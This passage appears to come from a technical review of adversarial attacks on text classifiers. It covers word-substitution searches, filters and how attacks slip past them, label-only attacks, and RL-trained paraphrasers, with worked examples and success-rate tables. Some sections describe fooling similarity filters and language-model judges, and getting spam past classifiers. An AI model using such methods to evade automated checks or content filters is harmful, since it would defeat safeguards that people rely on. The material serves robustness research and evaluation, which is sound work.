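Chiang and Lee tested the similarity filter by replacing one to ten words in each AG News story, at positions TextFooler had changed. Each version used one kind of replacement. Antonyms lowered the similarity about as much as synonyms did, and the scores did not distinguish right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms. Even common words picked at random usually left the similarity above roughly 0.80, not far below the 0.85 or so that many attacks require. The scores for the different kinds overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate good replacements from bad ones. Two stronger general-purpose encoders did no better. Two encoders tuned on human ratings of sentence similarity separated antonyms more clearly, but one of them still had trouble telling right-sense from wrong-sense synonyms.

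The finished adversarial examples support this. Right-sense synonyms made up 0.7% of the neighbours in the 30-candidate test and 0.8% of the words that TextFooler substituted in its successful attacks on BERT. Words in none of the named categories made up 91% of both. The comparison is rough because TextFooler chooses from 50 neighbours, not 30, but its filters seem to have barely changed the mix.

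More recent encoders have improved but are still unreliable. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), adding or removing a negation misled embedding models in 29.17% of cases. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) found that larger models generally register negation better than smaller ones, with one model family as an exception. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (2026) offers an explanation based on word overlap. People usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two, so the two versions have an average overlap of 0.715 (shared words divided by total distinct words), compared with only 0.062 for faithful restatements. Once the study held overlap constant, reversals no longer scored higher, and in 29 of 36 comparisons they moved the vector further than restatements did. The change in meaning does affect the vector, but shared words affect the similarity score more.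 An attack that swaps a few words leaves most of the text unchanged, so its similarity score starts high whatever the swaps do to the meaning.

Even so, USE similarity remains standard for measuring how well altered texts keep their meaning. *RL-ATTACK*, from November 2026, uses it.

### Part of speech, grammar and contradiction

A part-of-speech filter accepts a replacement only if it has the same part of speech, such as noun or verb, as the original word. This prevents some grammatical errors, but it still allows "worst" to replace "best" because both are adjectives. TextFooler's filter also makes an exception that lets nouns and verbs replace each other.

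Some attacks check fluency with a language model. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* allows a new word only if its GPT-2 log-probability is at most 2.0 lower than that of the word it replaces, so the new word can be up to about seven times less likely.

TextFooler-Adj adds LanguageTool, an open-source grammar checker, and rejects any text with new errors. Chiang and Lee tested the checker on 1,039 AG News items in which it had found no mistakes. They changed an average of 4.37 verbs per item to a wrong form, producing lines such as "IBM to hires even more new workers". LanguageTool reported an average of 0.97 errors per item, less than one for every four corrupted verbs.

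These gaps combine in TextFooler-Adj. Its high threshold for word similarity favours other forms of the same word, its part-of-speech filter lets a verb replace a noun, and its grammar checker often misses the resulting error. In a story about the recall vote against Venezuela's president Hugo Chávez, the attack produces "Recall Voted" in the headline and "world oil marketed" in the text. The strict similarity thresholds helped preserve the meaning, but the changes introduced grammatical errors that the attack was designed to avoid.

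An acceptability classifier is a broader grammar test, trained on sentences that linguists have marked as well-formed or not. The filter keeps texts whose predicted probability of being well-formed is above a cut-off, often 0.5. Unaltered headlines and tweets can fail this test, so it makes sense to compare the scores before and after the change.

Contradiction needs a different kind of model. An inference model reads two texts and estimates whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A filter can reject $x_{adv}$ when

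$$P(\text{contradiction}\mid x,x_{adv})>\tau,$$

or, more strictly, require each text to imply the other. *Sentence Smith* uses the test in reverse, keeping only pairs with a high contradiction score so that its altered sentences really do change the meaning. The test is well suited to catching "best" replaced by "worst". It is less use against "blood" replaced by "lineage", where the new text is merely different, and only the stricter rule would reject it. Inference models are also classifiers, and researchers attack them with the same methods.

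### Attacking the filter itself

If the filter is a fallible model, an attack can succeed by fooling the filter instead of the target. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, by John Morris, calls these cases second-order adversarial examples. In one, the target is an inference model that correctly predicts that "Two bearded men sit side by side" implies "Two men are sitting down". The attack changes the second sentence to "Two women are standing down", and the model correctly switches its prediction to contradiction. USE gives the two versions of the second sentence a similarity of 0.93, so an ordinary attack would count the switch as the target's mistake.

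Morris measured how easily this happens by attacking the similarity model directly. The attack replaces words with their WordNet antonyms, keeps only replacements that pass the GPT-2 fluency check, and succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays above $\epsilon$. In one film review, "please" became "displease", "love" became "hate" and "young" became "old", and USE still gave a similarity score of 0.92.

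Morris also ran an ordinary synonym attack on classifiers, using the same similarity model as the filter. A good filter should let many synonym attacks succeed before it lets antonym attacks through. Plotting one success rate against the other as $\epsilon$ varies gives a curve. The score, called ACCS, is the area under this curve divided by the product of the two attacks' highest success rates. It ranges from 0 for a useless filter to 1 for an ideal one. If the area is 0.105 and the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3, the score is 0.105/0.21, or 0.5.

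The study compared USE with BERTScore, which matches the two texts word by word. Each token (a word or piece of a word) has a vector $t_i$ in the original or $t'_j$ in the altered text, and each vector depends on the surrounding words. BERTScore finds the best match for every token and averages the results:

$$R=\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_i\max_j\cos(t_i,t'_j).$$

It computes the same average in the other direction and combines the two. USE scored higher on all nine combinations of dataset and classifier. The gap was widest for inference, where USE scored 0.730 and BERTScore 0.590 with one classifier, and it was almost zero for one film-review classifier, at 0.383 and 0.382. Morris concludes that USE is effective as a constraint and BERTScore nearly ineffectual. The scores support that ranking, but 0.383 is too low to call effective, and the paper concedes that neither filter did especially well.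 BERTScore did better in two simpler tests of telling paraphrases from non-paraphrases, one of which used synonym and antonym swaps. Morris suggests that BERTScore may be better at detecting one or two changed words and USE at detecting more.

This is compatible with Chiang and Lee's results, because a filter can beat BERTScore and still be poor. The two studies also tested the filter differently. Morris searched for antonym swaps that would pass the USE filter, wherever in the text they worked best. Chiang and Lee changed only words that TextFooler had changed and tried several kinds of replacement, which is closer to how the filter is used in practice.

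They conflict on one point. Morris found more than twice as many successful synonym attacks as antonym attacks, and took this as a sign that most published adversarial examples may be genuine. This assumes that every WordNet synonym is a faithful replacement. If three-quarters of them have the wrong sense, as Chiang and Lee found for PWWS, many of the examples counted as genuine are also second-order. The GPT-2 check may have removed some of these, but it tests only fluency and not whether the synonym has the right sense.

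### Language models as judges of meaning

A large language model can directly compare the meanings of two texts. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 score pairs from 1 (completely different) to 5 (identical in meaning). In a pilot, the BAE attack had a success rate of 99.6%. After people removed the examples that did not keep the meaning, 11.7% remained, compared with 13.3% when GPT-4 did the filtering. Across the five attacks in the pilot, the two figures never differed by more than 6.5 percentage points. On individual texts, GPT-4 gave exactly the same score as people 72% of the time and came within one point 99% of the time. However, a one-point difference can still change whether a text passes, because the two scores can fall on opposite sides of the cut-off of 3.

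GPT-4 is too slow and expensive to call at every step of a search, so Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, AVLLM, to imitate its scores. The table shows the results when they built different filters into four attacks on film reviews. GPT-4 made the final check, and the third column gives percentages of the successes in the second column.

| Filter | Success rate | Success rate after GPT-4's check | Seconds per success |
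|---|---|---|---|
| Each attack's own filters | 86.2% | 25.6% (30% of successes) | 2.9 |
| USE, at least 0.90 | 25.6% | 12.9% (50%) | 3.4 |
| USE, at least 0.95 | 4.7% | 3.5% (74%) | 7.3 |
| BERTScore, at least 0.95 | 22.9% | 9.1% (40%) | 8.1 |
| AVLLM, at least 3 | 52.3% | 37.8% (72%) | 34.1 |

A strict USE threshold yields texts about as reliable as AVLLM's, but only a tenth as many. Attacks filtered by AVLLM also find more acceptable examples than attacks using the original filters, because an attack that would have stopped at an unacceptable example has to keep searching. The comparison favours AVLLM, since GPT-4 both supplied its training scores and judged the results.

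Later evidence suggests that good models judge roughly as well as individual people. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) had two annotators and a Gemini model judge 150 pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.680 between the model and one annotator, 0.639 between the model and the other, and 0.634 between the two annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) formalizes this kind of comparison by testing whether the model matches the remaining annotators at least as well as the person it would replace does.

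A language-model judge's scores also depend on how its instructions are worded. *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026) found that language models differ widely in how they score a sentence against its negation. Switching Google's Gemma model from instructions that rewarded a shared topic to instructions that rewarded equivalence lowered its scores most for negated sentences, which keep the topic but reverse the claim. The paper tested this switch only on Gemma, but anyone using a judge to filter adversarial examples should ask explicitly about equivalence.

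Agreement on a fixed sample can also overstate how well a judge will do inside an attack. The search keeps producing texts until one passes, so it tends to find whatever the judge gets wrong. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) built two attacks in which one language model rewrites whole messages and another scores their similarity to the original. With Llama-3-70B in every role, the simpler attack got 74.0% of text-message spam past the classifier and the more elaborate one 63.5%. The researchers read the results and found that many of the simpler attack's messages were much shorter than the originals and contained only fragments of them, even though Llama had given them high similarity scores.

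Sultana and colleagues recommend GPT-4o as a better judge and set its passing score at 7, compared with 6 for Llama. Their manual check of both attacks also found false news rewritten with invented scenarios that had passed as similar, and spam whose links and phone numbers had been replaced with placeholders. They point out that a real spammer could put the links back by hand, but the message would then differ from the one the classifier had let through.

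## Searching for a change that flips the label

The filters leave a list of permitted replacements for each word. One replacement is often not enough to flip the label, so an attack has to search through combinations of them. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, give a formula for the number of combinations. If a text has $W$ words and each word has $T$ permitted substitutes, each position can hold $T+1$ words, counting the original, and the number of altered texts is

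$$(T+1)^W-1.$$

If ten words in a sentence have eight possible substitutes each, the sentence has $9^{10}-1$, or about 3.5 billion, altered versions. Trying them all would take about 40 days at a thousand queries a second. A practical search method tries a tiny share of them and uses the classifier's outputs to decide what to try next. It can miss an adversarial example, so a failed attack does not prove that none exists.

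### Greedy search with ranked words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, set out the search that TextFooler uses. It starts by estimating how much the classifier relies on each word. Write $p_y(x)$ for the classifier's confidence that $x$ has its correct label $y$, and $x_{\setminus i}$ for the text with word $i$ deleted. The importance of the word is

$$I_i=p_y(x)-p_y(x_{\setminus i}).$$

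If deleting a word changes the label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to that word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. It then drops stop words (common words such as "the" and "when") from the ranking and works down the list, replacing one word at a time.

In an invented example, a classifier rates the review "A dull plot and wooden acting" negative with a confidence of 0.92. The review has four content words, and three candidate replacements for each survive the filters.

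1. One query on the original returns 0.92.
2. Four more queries each delete one content word. The confidence falls to 0.61 without "dull" and 0.74 without "wooden", but only to 0.89 without "acting" and 0.90 without "plot". The search will therefore start with "dull" and go on to "wooden".
3. Three queries try the candidates for "dull". The confidence is 0.90 with "tedious", 0.84 with "dreary" and 0.66 with "drab". None of them flips the label, so the search keeps "drab".
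4. Three queries try the candidates for "wooden" in the altered text. The confidence is 0.71 with "lifeless", 0.57 with "stiff" and 0.44 with "stilted". The last one flips the label, and the search stops at "A drab plot and stilted acting".

If several candidates had flipped the label, TextFooler would have chosen the one with the highest sentence similarity to the original. This search takes $1+4+6=11$ queries, while an exhaustive search would have $4^4-1=255$ altered texts to try. TextFooler itself would need 13 queries, because it also scores the stop words "a" and "and" before discarding them.

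Real attacks need more queries because texts are longer and each word has more candidates. Jin and colleagues report that attacking BERT took an average of 166 queries for film reviews of about 20 words and 4,403 for news articles of about 885 words. Across their five classification datasets, the attack used between five and just over eight queries per word, so the number of queries grows roughly in line with text length.

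The search takes little computation because it never reconsiders a choice, but this means it can miss combinations that work. In the example, "tedious" and "lifeless" might have flipped the label together even though neither looked promising, but the search had already chosen "drab". The ranking can also be a poor guide, because deleting a word measures how much the classifier's output depends on that word, not how far the permitted synonyms can shift that output. Ranking "dull" first would not have helped if the filters had rejected every candidate to replace it. PWWS corrects for this by multiplying a word's importance by the effect of its best replacement, but it has to try every replacement before it makes the first change.

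### Beams, populations and swarms

A plain greedy search skips the ranking. In each round it tries every replacement for every unchanged word and keeps the best text. In the example, this takes 12 queries in the first round and 9 in the second, or 22 including the query for the original text. Beam search does the same but keeps the $b$ best texts. With $b=2$, the second round takes up to 18 queries, and a runner-up such as "A dull plot and stilted acting" stays available if the text with "drab" doesn't lead to a flipped label. The number of queries in both methods grows with the square of the text's length, since a longer text has more replacements to try in each round and may need more rounds.

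A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts, 60 in the version that Yoo and colleagues tested. Each starts as the original with one random word replaced. In every generation the algorithm picks pairs of parents, favouring those that lower the classifier's confidence most, and builds a child by taking each word from one parent or the other. For example, "A drab plot and wooden acting" and "A dull plot and stilted acting" can produce "A drab plot and stilted acting". The algorithm then replaces a random word in the child with its best candidate. It also carries the strongest text into the next generation unchanged. It stops when a text flips the label or after 20 generations.

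Particle swarm optimisation also keeps a population of texts, but it revises each one instead of combining pairs to produce new ones. It changes a word at random in each text, then copies in some words from the best version of that text found so far and some from the best text found so far in the population. In the original method, each position also has a velocity, which affects how likely its word is to change. Copying concentrates the search around good texts, while the random changes stop the swarm from converging too early.

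### Using the gradient

An attacker with full access can estimate the effect of a swap without trying it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, represent each character as a list of zeros with a single 1 marking which character it is. Changing character $a$ to $b$ at position $i$ moves the 1 from one place in the list to another. If $J$ is the classifier's loss, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label low confidence, the estimated effect of the swap is

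$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}.$$

One forward and one backward pass through the classifier give every derivative in this formula, for all positions and characters. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible swaps. HotFlip ranks them all using these derivatives, whereas a search that relied on queries would have to test each swap.

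The ranking is only an estimate, because replacing a character is not a small step. HotFlip therefore recalculates the gradient after each change and uses a beam search to find changes that work well together. Ebrahimi and colleagues tested it on a news classifier that reads text character by character. They allowed changes to up to 10% of the characters and required each altered word to be absent from the vocabulary, so that the attack could not turn one real word into another. The attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of stories, even when they required a confidence of 0.9 in the wrong label. In one story, changing "mood" to "mooP" was enough to change the label from world news to science and technology.

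The same method did far worse on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues used it to attack a film-review classifier. Each replacement had to have a similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech, and it could not replace a stop word or be another form of the original word. With full access to the model, they found 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. Gradients also add little when an attack uses them only to rank words. Yoo and colleagues found that ranking words by deleting or masking each one, which needs only confidence scores, did at least as well as ranking by gradients in 12 of 15 tests.

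GBDA, an attack that Chuan Guo and colleagues published in 2021, applies gradients to all positions at once. *PivotAttack* describes it as optimising a distribution of adversarial texts through the Gumbel-softmax, a standard way to make a random choice among discrete options differentiable. For each position $i$ the attack holds an adjustable score $\theta_{i,v}$ for every word $v$ in the vocabulary and converts the scores to weights:

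$$\pi_{i,v}=\frac{\exp\big((\theta_{i,v}+g_{i,v})/\tau\big)}{\sum_u \exp\big((\theta_{i,u}+g_{i,u})/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $g$ is random noise and $\tau$ is a temperature. The classifier receives a blend of word vectors, mixed according to these weights, instead of a single word's vector. The blend changes smoothly as the scores change, so the attack can follow the gradient as it would with an image. A low temperature puts nearly all the weight on one word, which keeps the blend close to real text. A spam filter accepts only text, so the attack ends by drawing actual words from the distribution and checking whether those texts still fool the classifier.

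### Comparing searches under equal constraints

New search methods often come with new filters, as TextFooler's did, so Yoo and colleagues compared searches while holding everything else fixed. They used three sources of replacements, each with its own filters, and set every similarity threshold to 0.9. All replacements had to keep the part of speech. Attacks could not alter a stop word or change the same word twice, but they could make any number of queries. The table shows some of the results against BERT, with the average number of queries in brackets. $W$ and $T$ are as before, $b$ is the beam width, $p$ the population size and $g$ the number of generations.

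| Search | Queries grow with | Film reviews, embedding neighbours | Film reviews, HowNet | Yelp reviews, WordNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, words in random order | $WT$ | 17.6% (12) | 48.8% (49) | 53.9% (118) |
| Greedy, words ranked by deletion | $WT$ | 17.0% (29) | 53.6% (59) | 54.3% (238) |
| Plain greedy | $W^2T$ | 20.6% (35) | 78.6% (214) | 63.2% (1,480) |
| Beam search, width 8 | $bW^2T$ | 21.8% (175) | 81.2% (632) | 67.3% (9,674) |
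| Genetic algorithm | $gpT$ | 21.8% (516) | 80.0% (1,670) | 62.1% (8,257) |
| Particle swarm | $gpWT$ | 21.8% (2,413) | 82.4% (2,039) | 74.9% (28,971) |

Beam search and particle swarms performed best, but the swarm used about six times as many queries on average for a success rate 1.2 percentage points higher. The genetic algorithm used more queries than the wide beam in 11 of 15 tests and beat its success rate in only one. Yoo and colleagues recommend using beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and using ranked greedy search for longer texts or when time is short.

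Changing the source of substitute words affected the success rate far more than any change of search method in the table. On the same film reviews and classifier, beam search succeeded on 21.8% with embedding neighbours and 81.2% with HowNet. The choice of search method also mattered much more with HowNet, where the best and worst methods were 34 points apart, than with embedding neighbours, where they were less than 5 points apart.

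*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why the values in the embedding column differ so little. The embedding contains 65,713 words, and at a similarity threshold of 0.9 a word has on average only 0.72 permitted neighbours. Words that have any neighbours have 2.63 on average, so nearly three-quarters have none. If a ten-word sentence followed these averages, about three of its words would have two or three replacements each, giving at most $4^3-1=63$ altered texts instead of billions. The other filters would remove some of those, leaving so few candidates that the choice of search method can make little difference.

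To test this, Berger and colleagues attacked BERT with methods that hardly search. One goes through the words in random order, tries a single random permitted replacement for each, and keeps it if the confidence falls. Another always takes the farthest permitted neighbour. A third keeps sampling at random and may change the same word more than once, which the benchmark did not allow. They ran these under the 0.9 thresholds and again with every filter removed, choosing from the 50 nearest neighbours. The table gives their results on film reviews.

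| Method | Success with filters (queries) | Success without filters (queries) | Words changed without filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, one pass | 11.5% (5) | 68.3% (12) | 50.6% |
| Farthest neighbour | 12.3% (5) | 78.3% (11) | 27.1% |
| Random, repeated | 17.3% (15) | 98.7% (16) | 37.5% |
| Greedy, ranked by deletion | 17.0% (30) | 99.8% (148) | 16.4% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 21.8% (175) | 100% (2,504) | 8.9% |

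Berger and colleagues conclude that simple heuristics suffice, that the benchmark's targets are too easy to break, and that its constraints are too strict for research on search methods to mean much. The repeated random method matched ranked greedy search with half the queries, which supports their view, but the one-pass heuristics reached only a little over half of the best success rate. The last column shows that searching can also reduce the number of words changed, which success rates don't measure. Without filters, almost any method flips the label, but beam search changed about one word in eleven, while repeated random sampling changed more than one in three. Replacing a third of a review's words may well change its meaning enough to make the new label correct.

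Their argument also applies mainly to the sparse embedding. They did not test HowNet, where Yoo and colleagues had found a wide gap between random order and beam search. The two papers are consistent if search matters in proportion to the number of permitted texts, which an evaluator can check before running a compute-intensive search.

Results from 2026 still mix the effect of a better search with the effect of looser constraints. The genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* lowered accuracy further than BAE and A2T did, but it doesn't constrain part of speech or similarity of meaning, while the other two filter by sentence similarity. It also averaged 92 queries per text, against 59 for BAE and 16 for A2T. In a review that says tears "cascade over the screen effortlessly", it replaced "the" with "per", a change the missing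 filters would have caught. The genetic search may be better than the other two, but this experiment can't establish that.

### Searching with labels alone

All of these methods except HotFlip and GBDA need confidence scores, so they don't work on a classifier that returns only labels. The usual solution is to replace words at random until the label flips, however much the text changes, and then move back towards the original, rejecting any step that restores the correct label. For example, the invented review might become "A tedious storyline and lifeless performance", which the classifier labels positive. The label stays positive when the attack puts back "plot" and then "acting". Putting back either "wooden" or "dull" makes it negative again, so the attack undoes those steps. The result is "A tedious plot and lifeless acting", the combination that greedy search missed. The attack can use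 its remaining queries to look for closer synonyms of "dull" and "wooden".

Label-only attacks differ mostly in how they make this return journey. Some evolve a population of misclassified texts. Others, such as TextHoaxer and LeapAttack, treat words as points in an embedding space and estimate which direction leads back towards the original. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, argue that these methods waste queries because they fix one position at a time and never revisit it. Their attack proposes a random synonym at any position that the starting text had changed, and decides whether the proposal deserves a query by computing

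$$\pi(x')=A(x')\cdot Q(x',x).$$

$Q$ measures quality as a weighted sum, with half the weight on changing few words and the rest on sentence similarity, grammar and fluency. $A$ is higher for positions that were often involved in label flips earlier in the search. The attack usually skips proposals that score poorly compared with the current text, without using a query, but it accepts some at random so that it doesn't get stuck.

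*PivotAttack* starts from the original text rather than a heavily altered one, on the grounds that the way back from an altered text is long and takes many queries. It looks for a small set of words that keeps the label from changing. To test a set, it keeps those words, randomly masks others, and counts how often the label stays the same. For "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" and "character" was enough to hold the label, though "great" was not quite enough on its own. The attack then replaces the words in the set it finds. Estimating how often the label stays the same takes many queries, so the attack uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which sends each new query to the word sets that are hardest to tell apart.

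### What current searches achieve

The success rate of a label-only attack depends heavily on whether the evaluator limits the number of changes. Without a limit, starting from a randomly altered text almost guarantees a flip, so the remaining queries improve the quality of the example but do little for the success rate. Guo and colleagues set no limit when they tested their attack and four earlier label-only attacks against BERT on film reviews, with 100 queries per text. All five attacks used the same random start, so they all succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores but also filters its candidates, reached 51.9% with the same number of queries.

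*PivotAttack* tests two of those earlier attacks, LeapAttack and TextHoaxer, with the same budget, also on BERT and film reviews. Their success rates were only 37.6% and 37.0%, respectively. LeapAttack changed an average of 17.0% of words in the *LBA* test and 5.0% in the *PivotAttack* test. The two BERT classifiers may have differed somewhat, but most of the gap in success rates probably comes from how much the attacks were allowed to change.

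For an unlimited attack, the share of words changed is the more informative figure, and the method of Guo and colleagues does better on it. With 50 queries per film review, it changed 14.0% of words, while the other four methods changed between 21.6% and 31.0%. The altered reviews still did not reliably keep their original label, since GPT-4o gave that label to only 66.2% of them, compared with 91.5% of the unaltered reviews. Guo and colleagues also attacked a GPT-4o model with the same number of queries and succeeded on 71.7% of film reviews, but they had to change about a fifth of the words.

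*PivotAttack* reports a success rate of 47.5% for its own method against BERT, compared with 36.3% to 41.3% for seven rival methods. Against a version of the language model Qwen2.5 fine-tuned as a classifier, the method flipped the labels of 32.1% of film reviews but only 3.9% of Yelp reviews. Part of its lead comes from a flexible limit on edits, which loosens when many queries remain. In a test on an older neural classifier, the method succeeded on 50.6% of film reviews and its nearest rival on 48.3%. When the researchers fixed the limit at 10% of words, the method's rate fell to 47.2%. Choosing the set of words at random instead of searching for it gave 46.0%, so the search added only 4.6 percentage points on these short texts.

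Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) provide the clearest current comparison in *OASIS*. They allowed each attack 1,000 queries and changes to at most 10% of the words, and required a sentence similarity of at least 0.9. The table shows success rates for four of the seven label-only attacks they compared on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews. WordCNN and DistilBERT are small classifiers, and "zero-shot" means that Qwen2.5 had no training for the task.

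| Attack | WordCNN | DistilBERT | Qwen2.5, zero-shot | Qwen2.5, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimeAttack | 35.3% | 31.6% | 47.2% | 22.9% |
| HQAAttack | 36.5% | 43.8% | 18.5% | 37.5% |
| LeapAttack | 36.5% | 18.7% | 34.6% | 35.4% |
| TextHoaxer | 34.1% | 36.6% | 11.6% | 29.2% |
| Chain of three attacks | 52.3% | 44.8% | 48.7% | 42.0% |

HQAAttack is the strongest attack on the fine-tuned model but does badly on the zero-shot one, while LimeAttack does the reverse. An evaluator who runs only one of them could rank the two models' robustness in the wrong order.

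The attacks also succeed on different texts, which is why the chain in the last row does better than any of its members. It runs HQAAttack, then VIWHard and then TextHacker, each starting again from the original text with the remaining queries. Chen, Xiao and Liang selected this sequence once, using 100 film reviews and a BERT classifier, and reused it everywhere else. A chain of the three attacks that were strongest on their own did worse, apparently because they tend to succeed on the same texts. Puzzlingly, that chain succeeded on 49.5% of Yahoo questions against the fine-tuned model, although HQAAttack, which runs first in the chain, succeeded on 55.8% alone.

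A 10% limit leaves little to search in short texts. A sentence of fewer than ten words can't be changed at all, and an 18-word sentence can have only one word replaced. With 50 candidates per word, that is at most 900 altered texts, fewer than the query budget, so a program could try them all. The large differences between the attacks suggest that several use their queries inefficiently on such texts. The strict limits also don't guarantee good English. One of the chain's successes on DistilBERT begins "coldly are now two signs that".

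A deployed system may not allow even 100 queries. In *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines*, Bethany, Choo and colleagues (2026) allow ten queries per text against systems that retrieve evidence and judge whether a claim is true or false. TextFooler's ranking step alone would exceed that limit on a claim of more than nine words, and these systems return no confidence scores. The researchers therefore ran TextFooler and similar attacks against substitute models and submitted the results to the real targets. Against systems built on modern language models, at most 3.90% succeeded. A language model that rewrote the whole claim, using the ten verdicts as feedback, had success rates of 19.95% to 40.34%. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because the word-level attacks could not learn from the real target.

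## Generating whole rewrites

Attacks that replace words one at a time can't reorder clauses, merge two sentences or turn a statement into a question. A language model that rewrites the whole text can do all of this, and it produces each candidate in one go instead of building it up over dozens of queries. But it can also drop a clause or invent a detail anywhere in the text, whereas a synonym attack that changes two words in twenty leaves the other eighteen alone.

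### Early paraphrase networks

Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks*, trained a neural network to paraphrase a sentence in a requested grammatical structure. They trained it on over 50 million sentence pairs, made by machine-translating the Czech half of a Czech-English collection into English and pairing each translation with the collection's own English sentence. A parser labelled the structure of both sentences in each pair. The network turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure" when the requested structure began with a prepositional phrase. A sentiment classifier that had labelled the original correctly mislabelled this paraphrase.

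This attack wrote its paraphrases without using the target classifier. It paraphrased each sentence in ten structures and succeeded if the classifier mislabeled any of the results. It succeeded on 41.8% of film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for ten plain translations into Czech and back. Crowd workers gave the original label to 77.1% of a sample of the attack's adversarial examples and to 68.1% of the back-translated ones. Many of the invalid examples probably came from forcing a sentence into a structure that couldn't fit its content. For example, the paraphrase of a review that called a film "moody, heartbreaking, and filmed in a natural, unforced style" dropped "moody" and "heartbreaking" and referred to the film as "he".

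### Training a paraphraser against the classifier

Roth and colleagues gave the paraphraser feedback from the target. They began with a version of T5, a pre-trained model that turns one text into another, that could already paraphrase. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that score well. For an original $x$ with correct label $y$ and a rewrite $x'$, the reward is

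$$r=\max\big(0,\min(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta\,V)\big),\qquad V=p_y(x)-p_y(x').$$

$V$ is the fall in the target's confidence in the correct label. The switch $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite meets every acceptability constraint and 0 if it breaks any. The multiplier $\eta$ is 35, and the cap $\alpha$ is 10. If a rewrite meets every constraint and lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.35, then $V=0.55$ and $35\times0.55=19.25$, which the cap reduces to 10. If the same rewrite breaks one constraint, its reward is zero.

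Because the reward is capped, any fall in confidence of more than about 0.29 earns the full 10 points, whether or not the label flips. For example, a rewrite that lowers the confidence from 0.90 to 0.60 earns all 10 points, even though with only two labels the classification is still correct at 0.60.

Five constraints decide the value of $\delta$:

| Requirement | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
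| Same label | Probability, from an inference model, that the rewrite contradicts the original | Below 0.2 |
| Same meaning | Cosine between the two sentence vectors | At least 0.8 |
| Well-formed English | Probability from an acceptability classifier | At least 0.5 |
| Similar length | Difference in characters | At most 30 |
| No tacked-on contrast | Linking phrase such as "however" at the start or end | None, unless the original has one there |

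The training method is REINFORCE, one of the oldest algorithms of its kind. For each original, the model samples one rewrite, and the algorithm adjusts the model to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=-R\,\log\pi(x'\mid x),\qquad R=r-b(x)-\beta D_{KL},$$

where $\pi(x'\mid x)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to that rewrite. If $R$ is positive, the adjustment makes the rewrite more likely, and if $R$ is negative, less likely.

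The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of 48 rewrites that the model recently produced for the same original. Almost any rewrite of an easily attacked text gets a high reward, so subtracting the baseline shows whether this rewrite did better than usual for its text. This makes training faster and steadier. The last term, the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model has moved from the paraphraser it started as. It compares the two versions' log-probabilities for the rewrite, averaged over its tokens. The term is meant to keep the text coherent, and its weight $\beta$ is 0.4.

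If the usual reward for a review is 6 and the drift is 0.5, a rewrite with a reward of 10 has $R=10-6-0.2=3.8$ and becomes more likely. One that breaks a constraint has $R=0-6-0.2=-6.2$ and becomes less likely. The drift penalty is small beside the reward, so the model had a lot of room to move away from ordinary paraphrasing. At a drift of 1, the trained model gives the tokens of its rewrite about 2.7 times the probability that the original paraphraser does, yet this lowers $R$ by only 0.4.

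### Success rates and their cost

Roth and colleagues tested the method on Rotten Tomatoes film reviews and on Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from financial news labelled positive, neutral or negative from an investor's point of view. All the texts were at most 32 tokens long. The trained model writes 48 rewrites of each text, and the attack succeeds if at least one meets the constraints and gets a wrong label. Before the extra training, the paraphraser succeeded on 14.5% of film reviews when it generated text by beam search. Afterwards it succeeded on 85.5%. (The paper's running text gives 61.9%, but its two results tables agree on 85.5%.)

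They also ran word-level attacks under the same five constraints. The strongest was a beam search that could replace, add or delete words using a language model's suggestions. Average queries per text are in brackets.

| Attack | Film reviews | Financial news |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 67.7% (52) | 50.9% (72) |
| BAE | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) |
| Genetic algorithm, embedding neighbours | 86.9% (512) | 76.1% (860) |
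| Beam search, language-model edits | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) |

The paraphraser comes close to the strongest search with about a twentieth of the queries or less. On average, 19.6 of its 48 rewrites are adversarial for each film review and 27.6 for each financial news text, while the searches stop after finding one adversarial example per text.

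But the figure of 48 leaves out the queries used in training. The training set had 2,972 film reviews. Scoring 48 rewrites of each to update the baselines takes about 143,000 queries, and the training could repeat this up to 100 times. The beam search would need about 350,000 queries for the whole test set of 359 reviews, so training has used more by the third round. The trained paraphraser suits an attacker who has a very large number of texts to disguise, or a private copy of the target to train against. An attacker with a few hundred texts who has to query a metered service would do better with a search.

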